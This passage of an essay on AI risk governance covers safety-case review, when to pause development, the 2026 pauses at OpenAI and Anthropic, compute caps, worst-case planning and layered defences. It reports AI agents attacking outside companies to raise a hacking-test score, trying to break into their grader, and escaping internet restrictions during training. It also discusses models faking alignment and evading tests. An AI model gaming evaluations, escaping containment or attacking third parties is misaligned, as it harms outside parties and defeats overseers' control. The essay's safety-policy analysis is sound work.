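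Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against the model, so that reviewers hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for care, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument would be unhelpful, and OpenAI already uses much the same idea in its dissent reports.

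A regulator could also test the reviewers by planting serious errors in some of the safety cases they receive, as Murray and colleagues did when they altered a reviewer's baseline probabilities. If reviewers regularly approved the flawed cases, the regulator would have good reason to stop relying on their approval.

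## When to act: early, late or in step with the evidence

A reviewer who is willing to reject a model must also do so in time to prevent harm. Evidence about the dangers of AI improves as models become more capable, but the dangers grow too. A government that halts development early might give up large benefits because of a threat that never existed. If it waits for proof, it might not get any until there is already a system that nobody can switch off.

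### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible projects, such as building on wild land. They showed that if people expect to learn more later, keeping both options open in the meantime is worth something, which a simple comparison of building now with never building leaves out.

Suppose a company could build a powerful AI system this year or next year. There is a 90 per cent chance that the system is safe. A safe system is worth 10 for each of these two years that the company has it. An unsafe one causes a disaster worth −100, whenever the company builds it. If the company waits, a year of research will show whether the system is safe.

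Build now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Wait, then build only if it is safe: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Never building is worth 0, so building now looks attractive until somebody considers waiting, which is better still.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the company learns. If it learned nothing, building a year later would be worth −1, and the company would do better never to build. If the research would catch an unsafe system with probability s, waiting is worth 10s − 1, which is more than building now only if s is above 90 per cent.

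For much the same reason, Amodei rejects the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. In his September 2026 essay, he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" of evidence by comparison. He has a fair point about laboratory research, but a pause would also have given people time to secure data centres, write laws and negotiate with other countries, none of which requires a capable model.

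### Which choice is irreversible?

In the example, building is the step that cannot be undone. Real development has several steps, some easier to undo than others. A company can delete a model it has trained and kept private, although its staff will still know how to make another. It cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Loss of control may be irreversible by definition.

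A pause is usually easier to undo, because the company can start training again. But that isn't always true. If a rival used the time to set up a permanent dictatorship, restarting would not help. Let r be the chance of this during the year of waiting, and suppose that it would also be worth −100 and that building now would prevent it. Waiting is then worth

9(1 − r) − 100r = 9 − 109r

This is more than 8 only if r is below about 0.9 per cent, so even a slight fear of a rival can turn an argument for waiting into one for building. A very long halt might also become permanent, and people who die during any delay never get the benefits.

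The case for keeping options open is therefore strongest for short delays and for preparations that make a longer one possible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls such preparation "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, thinks there is a strong case for having the option to slow down even if people never use it. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could accept this too, as long as the brakes were not too expensive and were hard to misuse.

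### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a set action if a stated condition is met. Holden Karnofsky described the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help.

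These promises appealed to people who disagreed about the risk. Someone who expected such a model within a year and someone who never expected one could support the same promise, because the second person expected never to have to act on it. They had to agree on what would count as evidence of danger, but not on how likely it was to appear. Companies could also keep working until the condition was met, which made the promises much easier to accept than an immediate pause.

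But the condition has to become visible before the harm does, and the promise is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, is meant to deal with rivals by involving every developer. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses certain work and the others, once notified, pause related work. They resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it.

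In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's framework still committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in August the company had to decide what that commitment meant.

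### The pauses of 2026

By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly discussing restraint. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. The US government had already begun to intervene in releases. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These measures limited who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

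In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked two outside companies to get a higher score on a test of hacking skills. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei's September essay describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

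In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Fortune quotes the letter's warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask any company to stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, which were that the companies were trying to shape regulation in their own favour, were naive about China, and could in theory stop by themselves. The last criticism is fair about a company's own training, but no company can by itself build a system for checking its competitors.

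On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff did smaller ones to gather "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. Many other research jobs involving Astra or cyberattacks remained paused until they could meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

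In a statement quoted on a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Fortune put it more strongly, writing that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. Under OpenAI's policy, being unable to rule out that level was enough to trigger a response, so the commitment led to action before anyone had proved the danger. But the company had promised to pause development, and it paused only part of it, for a period it chose.

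OpenAI's next halt, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader and stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the halt also covered use of the models with tools, and that an agent in a training run had got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. This time the evidence was a failure of containment that had already happened. It was a useful warning because the agent did little damage, but a more capable one might have done a great deal before anyone stopped it.

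On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting it to do so. The main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, according to a passage from his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also paused some model launches.

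This decision also rested on more general evidence. A few weeks earlier, the non-profit METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports the estimate and that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

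A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, so that it would give up little by delaying. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement. The evaluators Anthropic has let into the company might be able to tell, if they can see what its computers were scheduled to do.

### Braking before the cliff

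These decisions did not settle how much AI development should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing it without stopping. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

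He changed his mind about the pace because AI now speeds up AI research and because of the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

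The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes the pause to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, so that the two can negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects that making the risk very low will take many years. America's lead over China is far shorter, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough.

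Most of this disagreement is about whether alignment research will take a year or two or many years. American companies could perhaps find the time within their lead if Amodei is right about how quickly the research can succeed. If Lifland is right, they can't, and a plan without China only postpones the problem. Nobody has good evidence about how long the research will take, which is a reason to start talks before anyone knows they are necessary.

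Westover compares relying on safety cases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who can see the edge might find that the brakes are weaker than expected. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car that slows by 5 metres per second every second stops in about 63 metres. With brakes half as strong, it needs 125 metres, so a driver who starts braking 80 metres from the edge goes over. At 50 kilometres an hour, even the weak brakes would stop the car in 39 metres.

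That last figure supports Amodei, because a moderate reduction in speed makes it much easier to stop. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, puts the car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has no idea how far away the edge is and ought to stop at once. After the September essay, he compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50, but after the second essay, with its 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. With weak brakes, a car at that speed still needs about 110 metres to stop.

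When to act depends on how early developers can detect danger by testing their models, and on how long it takes to stop. OpenAI can halt a research job in seconds, whereas an agreement between governments could take years to negotiate, so negotiations would have to start long before the danger is close.

Westover has other reasons to think that safety cases lead companies to stop too late. Even if a company doesn't deploy a dangerous model, someone could steal the model or the methods for making it. A promise to stop later is also hard to believe, while a company that pauses now, at a real sacrifice, shows that it is serious. Westover admits that safety cases could also hold companies back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

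People who favor pressing on can point out that the incidents of 2026 did little damage and that companies fixed at least some of the weaknesses those incidents revealed. More capable models could help secure computers and speed up safety research, so a halt now might come before the best tools arrive. They also expect large benefits from AI and fear that China will not slow down. These are serious reasons against a long halt by one country, but they leave open what to do if the next models turn out to be too dangerous to build safely in the time available. Carlsmith says that anyone who accepts that such a situation is realistic, but opposes restraint even then, has in effect decided that "our plan is to die". Anyone who would press on without preparing a way to stop would need to be very confident that stopping will never be necessary.

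### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has used a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay several of these measures would cause. The estimates refer to different milestones, and the figures in the first three rows are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Other research continues |
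| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks before nearly all office work is | The wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year before AI research accelerates explosively | It starts in January 2027 |

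Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is small because a company that postpones one training run can keep testing new methods and improving its existing models, and use what it learns when the run begins. But Anthropic's decision was mainly about making the next model safer and harder to steal, so the number of days gained is a poor measure of it. Six weeks could be enough to fix a serious security weakness, even if progress towards more powerful AI hardly slows.

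A waiting period works differently, because it weakens the loop in which each model helps to build the next. If a new model would make research m times as fast as the old one does, waiting w days to use it costs about

w × (1 − 1/m)

days of progress. With a 14-day wait, that is just over a day if the new model is 10 per cent better at speeding up research, and a week if it is twice as good. The losses add up over many models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give the same explanation for the modest effect: research carries on with a model that is only slightly behind. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their results are similar to Lifland's, but they used the same AI Futures Project model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

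Gould and Bostock point out that none of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. In these estimates, only the compute cap delays anything by a year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job run on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Companies would then move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety work. In their illustrative example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, so a cap of 15 per cent would cut that share by about three quarters.

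Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough and admit that the line between capabilities and safety research is hard to draw. A limit on the share of compute also becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If that company's total compute grew fourfold, 15 per cent would be nearly as much as it used for capabilities research before the cap. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more lasting.

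An earlier set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starts with a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Later rules could require companies to use perhaps 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Another option would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research, a much longer wait than Amodei's. The most ambitious option would limit existential risk directly, for example to less than 1 per cent per month. That figure was only an illustration, but a company just under the limit could run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

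### One company's restraint

The Axios article about the July letter describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by racing even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose the payoffs for two companies are as follows, with A's first:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed down.

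This description may not fit companies whose leaders believe a race could kill everyone, including themselves. If that danger reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each company would rather slow down as long as it trusts the other to do so. They would then need good evidence about each other's behaviour more than they would need punishments. Evaluators inside each company and verified disclosures of compute could provide some of that evidence. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support, because the law makes them difficult.

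Without coordination, a company can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead. If it is three months ahead and stops for six, a competitor catches up halfway through and carries on. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is a large part of a lead of a few months, so it is a real sacrifice, and one that a single company would find very hard to keep making.

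A slowdown by all American companies would achieve more, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. They train their own models on the American models' answers, a method called distillation, and could also steal algorithms or weights. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. Westover likewise thinks the American lead is larger than it looks. How much an American slowdown would hold China back depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is uncertain.

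Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a cautious company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if they build it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. If they stop and the competitor carries on, the chance falls by 20 percentage points. The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it. If three companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three keep racing. The reasoning also doesn't rule out a joint slowdown, which might raise the chance of a good outcome above 80 per cent.

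Amodei believes that restraint spreads without a treaty through a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract good staff and competitors copy those practices to keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that a company that stays in the lead also makes the others race faster towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says the method still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for staying ahead no matter what. The method is also poorly suited to a long pause, because it works best for practices that are cheap or popular with recruits.

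### How restraint can backfire

Even a coordinated slowdown could make things worse. Carlsmith worries most that an international agreement might concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian regimes an advantage. Poorly designed restrictions might also provoke a political backlash without making anyone much safer.

A slowdown could also create an "overhang", in which chips and ideas pile up and AI suddenly becomes much more capable when the slowdown ends. For instance, if a country limited only its largest training runs, companies could keep buying chips and testing new methods, then combine them in one very large run once the limit was lifted. Society would have little time to adapt. Limiting research compute as well would reduce the overhang, but it wouldn't stop people from having ideas.

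Algorithms are hard to control because a better training method might exist only in a few researchers' heads, whereas inspectors can look for large data centres. Suppose methods become three times as efficient every year, and a secret project has a tenth of the compute that the largest developer had when an agreement began. With access to the latest methods, the project could match what that developer could do at the start after about two years. An agreement can therefore hold for a while and then become steadily less reliable.

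People would also have to decide how a slowdown ends. Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and permission to continue "green-lighting". For a halt, inspectors mainly need to find out whether anyone is still training large models. Green-lighting would require countries that don't trust one another to agree that a new system was safe, perhaps after sharing secrets about how it works. Carlsmith warns that if the halt can't last long, countries that put off working out how to green-light will face the problem almost immediately.

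## Planning for the worst case

People who prepare for more capable AI don't know how dangerous it will be or how hard to control. Worst-case planning means choosing measures by how well they would work if things went badly. It is less strict than maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes.

A planner might assume that an intelligent adversary is searching for every weakness, and try to break the safeguards herself. She might assume that alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, is as hard as it could plausibly be, and fund research that doesn't rely on today's methods. Or she might assume that the worst plausible event, such as a model escaping, has already happened, and decide in advance who can shut down which data centres. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses "worst-case" differently, to mean measures against particularly bad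 outcomes as an alternative to concentrating on alignment.

### The security mindset

Engineers mostly think about how to make things work, while security experts think about how somebody could make them fail. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) remembers opening a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. His friend was surprised that a company would mail ants, but Schneier noticed that it would mail them to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

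An adversary makes rare failures much more likely. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky's dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, someone trying a billion random inputs every second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one quickly.

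Yudkowsky contrasts the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia". A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that a thief might read the file of users' passwords, so she encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But a thief who can read the password file can probably read the key too. It is better to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against what a user types but that is very hard to turn back into the password. The system then stays fairly safe even if somebody steals the file.

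The equivalent for AI is to avoid relying on guesses about what a system can do. Yudkowsky suggests that if a system improves by more than a set amount, it should stop until a programmer has checked the improvement. Then nobody has to predict how fast it could improve, or notice in time to press a button.

### Reasons to assume the worst

Researchers often assume the worst case without saying why. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguished several reasons for this assumption in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), after noticing that he had been confusing two of them.

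One reason to plan for the worst case is that a hostile AI system would be working against you. If ten clever people check its plans, it will probably find a harmful plan that they miss. Even if only one possible plan in a million is harmful, that rarity offers little protection, because the system is looking for that one.

Training a model is different, because the training process isn't trying to harm anyone. It will probably produce a dangerous model if most of the models it could produce are dangerous, but probably not if only one in a million is. People who treat training as an adversary will therefore worry too much about rare cases.

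Another reason to plan for the worst case is that a solution to the hardest version of a problem also works for easier ones. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though this is seldom true, because a code that is secure against such an eavesdropper is also secure against one who reads fewer. A reader of Shlegeris's post added that the worst case is often much simpler to think about than a realistic one.

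Many unlikely problems can add up to a substantial risk. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the people who label an AI system's training data, but he can imagine perhaps 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one will.

A cryptographer who is told that a scenario is far-fetched can agree that it is unlikely and work on it anyway. Someone who fears a hostile AI system should be slower to agree, because the system could make an otherwise unlikely event happen.

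### Easy, medium and hard worlds

Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, compares the possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, a notoriously difficult problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine. Hubinger thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, and sees little evidence against this. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Jan Leike says alignment work is still "on easy mode", because the models so far haven't really been superhuman.

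It might seem cautious to put all available effort into the hardest case. The objection is that this effort could be wasted if the hardest case is hopeless or very improbable. Shlegeris shows why with a logistic curve, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between alignment progress, a, and the difficulty of the problem, d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The slope of this curve is P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 50 per cent. At that point, a little more progress does about 25 times as much good as it would if P were 1 or 99 per cent.

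Suppose a funder can double the odds of success in one of three possible worlds. The probabilities are invented:

| World | Chance that we live in it | Success now | Success with extra effort | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 99% | 99.5% | 0.2 points |
| Medium | 20% | 50% | 66.7% | 3.3 points |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.3 points |

The funder should choose the medium world, even though it is the least likely of the three, unless its probability falls below about 2 per cent. Returns diminish as the chance of success rises, but the funder would have to double the odds of success in the medium world six times before the hard world became the better choice.

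Yudkowsky makes the same point about hopeless projects in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Good advice might improve a project's odds fivefold, but if the odds were a million to one against, they would still be 200,000 to one against. The same improvement would raise a 15 per cent chance of success to 47 per cent.

Which scenarios to work on depends on how likely you think doom is. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent should work on worlds that are worse than she expects, and someone who puts it at 95 per cent should work on worlds that are better. The first person is aiming at the cases that could go either way, though her work can look like worst-case planning.

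The table is based on the doubtful assumption that effort has the same effect on the odds in every world. If a global halt could raise the chance of survival in the hard world from 1 to 30 per cent, the overall gain would be 8.7 points, far more than in the medium world. The possibility of a hard world would then be a good reason to prepare a halt, even though more of the usual research would help little there. Other measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, are useful in all three worlds, so we can justify them without knowing which one we live in. Carlsmith similarly thinks that safety in every possible case is probably not the best target for extra resources, but that it is well worth improving our chances if the problem turns out to be extremely hard.

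### Prevention, response and resilience

Defence in depth means using several protective layers, so that one failure does not cause disaster. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Against an engineered pandemic, prevention might mean secure laboratories, response might mean rapid detection and quarantine, and resilience might mean isolated shelters with their own food.

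The probability of extinction from a given danger is

p = c × g × e

The overall risk, p, is the product of three probabilities: c, that the danger gets past prevention; g, that it then gets past the response; and e, that it then defeats resilience. Halving any of them halves p, so planners should ask which one they can halve most easily. If c is 10 per cent and g is 50 per cent, taking five percentage points off c halves the risk, while taking five off g cuts it by only a tenth.

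Some layers are hardly worth strengthening. Once a large asteroid hits the Earth, almost nothing can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. In most other cases, each layer gets more expensive to improve as people spend more on it, so a large budget does the most good when it is spread across all three.

If each layer fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three layers at once. In every row of this table, each layer considered alone still fails 10 per cent of the time:

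| Chance of the shared cause | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |

A 1 per cent chance of a shared cause of failure makes total failure about 11 times as likely. At 10 per cent, the second and third layers add no protection. Testing each layer separately would give the same result in all four cases.

### Why capable AI defeats several layers at once

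Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class AI as an "agency risk", in which, unlike an asteroid impact, somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate people's plans to survive. An AI system able to get past its developer's containment would probably also be good at hiding from investigators, setting governments against one another and finding weaknesses in emergency plans. The same ability could therefore cause several defences to fail together.

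Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of getting past prevention. A system that does so must be very capable, so it might then have a 70 per cent chance of defeating the response and, if it succeeds, a 70 per cent chance of defeating resilience. The overall risk is 4.9 per cent, 49 times what it would be if the three layers were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of failing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how the layers might affect one another.

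The methods developers use to align models also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail. The cheap techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers or on another model's ratings, shared almost all of these conditions. For example, they could all fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if its abilities jumped suddenly. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were expensive or would make models less capable, so companies have little reason to use them.

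Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that don't depend on training. These safeguards may be the most useful additions because they are more likely to fail for different reasons than training techniques do. Suppose a company's main technique fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second technique that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first does, would leave a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons would reduce that chance to 3 per cent.

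Yudkowsky distrusts plans that consist only of weak layers. He writes that someone who knows little about cryptography might apply 20 home-made codes in a row, and an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon. He wants one defence that ought to work by itself, with others behind it in case it fails.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers check a model for misalignment in about half a dozen largely independent ways, because no single method is reliable enough. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The checks would include studying the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If developers found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model after release.

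The plan is meant mainly for worlds of medium difficulty, and a calculation shows why. Let a be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, and m the chance that the tests miss a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is

(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m)

Suppose the tests miss 1 per cent of misaligned models. If half of all attempts to train an aligned model succeed, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the chance is about 50 per cent, although the tests are just as good. The developers would then need about 50 attempts on average before a model passed, so a long series of failures should make them suspicious of the model that finally passes.

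Anthropic accepts that repeated attempts can select for models that evade the tests, and that the plan may stop working once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. It recommends that researchers who know every test build a deliberately misaligned model and try to make it pass them all. If they succeed, the tests need improving, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

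Yudkowsky's standard is the better one wherever a strong defence exists, but nobody yet has one against loss of control. Until someone does, developers must choose between relying on imperfect layers of defence and not building the system. If they do build it, some layers should not depend on outwitting it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against using computers to store plans for a power cut. Emergency plans for an escaped model likewise shouldn't rely on networks that the model could control.

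### Looking for the missing part

A plan can have many layers and still lack something essential. Carlsmith identifies three factors that safe development depends on:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop more capable AI safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a development involves.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

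He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime coats some surfaces. Touching the slime releases poison gas, but a heat lamp can melt it safely. Safety progress is the heat lamp, risk evaluation is the torch that shows where the slime is, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have cleared the path.

A company needs good tests to know when to stop development, and it also needs to be willing to stop, or it would build its next model even knowing how dangerous it was. A government that halted development without funding safety research would have no safe way to end the halt.

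*Putting up Bumpers* covers safety progress and risk evaluation in some detail, but restraint depends partly on people outside the company. Anthropic says the plan may need a lot of time, which competitors and regulators would have to allow. The leaders of MIRI prefer a global pause, followed by efforts to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. That plan has plenty of restraint and a possible source of safety progress, but the pause would have to last as long as the research takes.

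The three factors are most useful for finding gaps. They don't show how much of each is enough, and a careless competitor's mistakes can still harm a careful developer.

Planning backwards can reveal other gaps. The planner starts with an outcome in which humanity is safe and asks what would have to happen just before it. Carlsmith considers two acceptable outcomes, one in which people safely gain the benefits of superintelligence and one in which they avoid disaster but give up some of those benefits. The four ways to survive in *AI Survival Stories* could also serve as starting points.

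One way to plan is to work backwards from a distant goal, such as safe superintelligence. Before building it, people would need to know how to align it. Human researchers may be too slow to find out in time, so they might first need AI systems that can do alignment research. Before trusting those systems, they would need a way to detect sabotage. They would need it before the systems were capable enough to hide what they were doing, so sabotage detection is a problem to work on now.

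Planning for the worst case also means setting deadlines. *The Checklist* divides the work into stages. In the last stage, AI systems act so fast and with such high stakes that people probably could not recover from a major error. People must therefore solve the main safety problems before that stage begins.

Carlsmith calls the intermediate goals "waystations" and warns that people who reach one still need a route from there to a safe outcome. Any step on a long route could fail, so planners need more than one route.

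### A climb to Armageddon?

All of this assumes that safety measures make people safer. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that they may make people less safe. Its example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

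The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at the first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

On this argument, we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't apply the argument to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

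An example shows how the argument could work. Suppose a failure in the first generation of AI would kill 10,000 people, and the toll rises tenfold with each generation, so that a failure in the seventh would kill everyone. Development stops after the first failure. If each generation has a 50 per cent chance of failing, there is only a 1.6 per cent chance of reaching the seventh. Safety measures that cut the chance of failure to 10 per cent raise the chance of reaching it to 53 per cent. They make extinction far more likely, even though each generation is safer.

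Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. In the example, each generation's chance of failure would have to fall more than tenfold to make up for the rising death toll. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this can continue for long, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and the last few improvements are the hardest. They argue that even if safety keeps up on average, it will sometimes fall behind, and later lapses do more damage.

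People who favour mitigation reject the second premise. They would put a net under the climber, so that a fall from higher up need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nets can fail too, and that some harm, such as death, can't be undone. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be useful, because a falling climber could grab them. Response and resilience measures for AI could work the same way.

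Others object that looking only at the first failure is a mistake. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but fewer people die in total. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but doubt that AI resembles it, since nobody can be sure that later disasters are inevitable. Safety measures might also bring the worst disaster closer by attracting investment.

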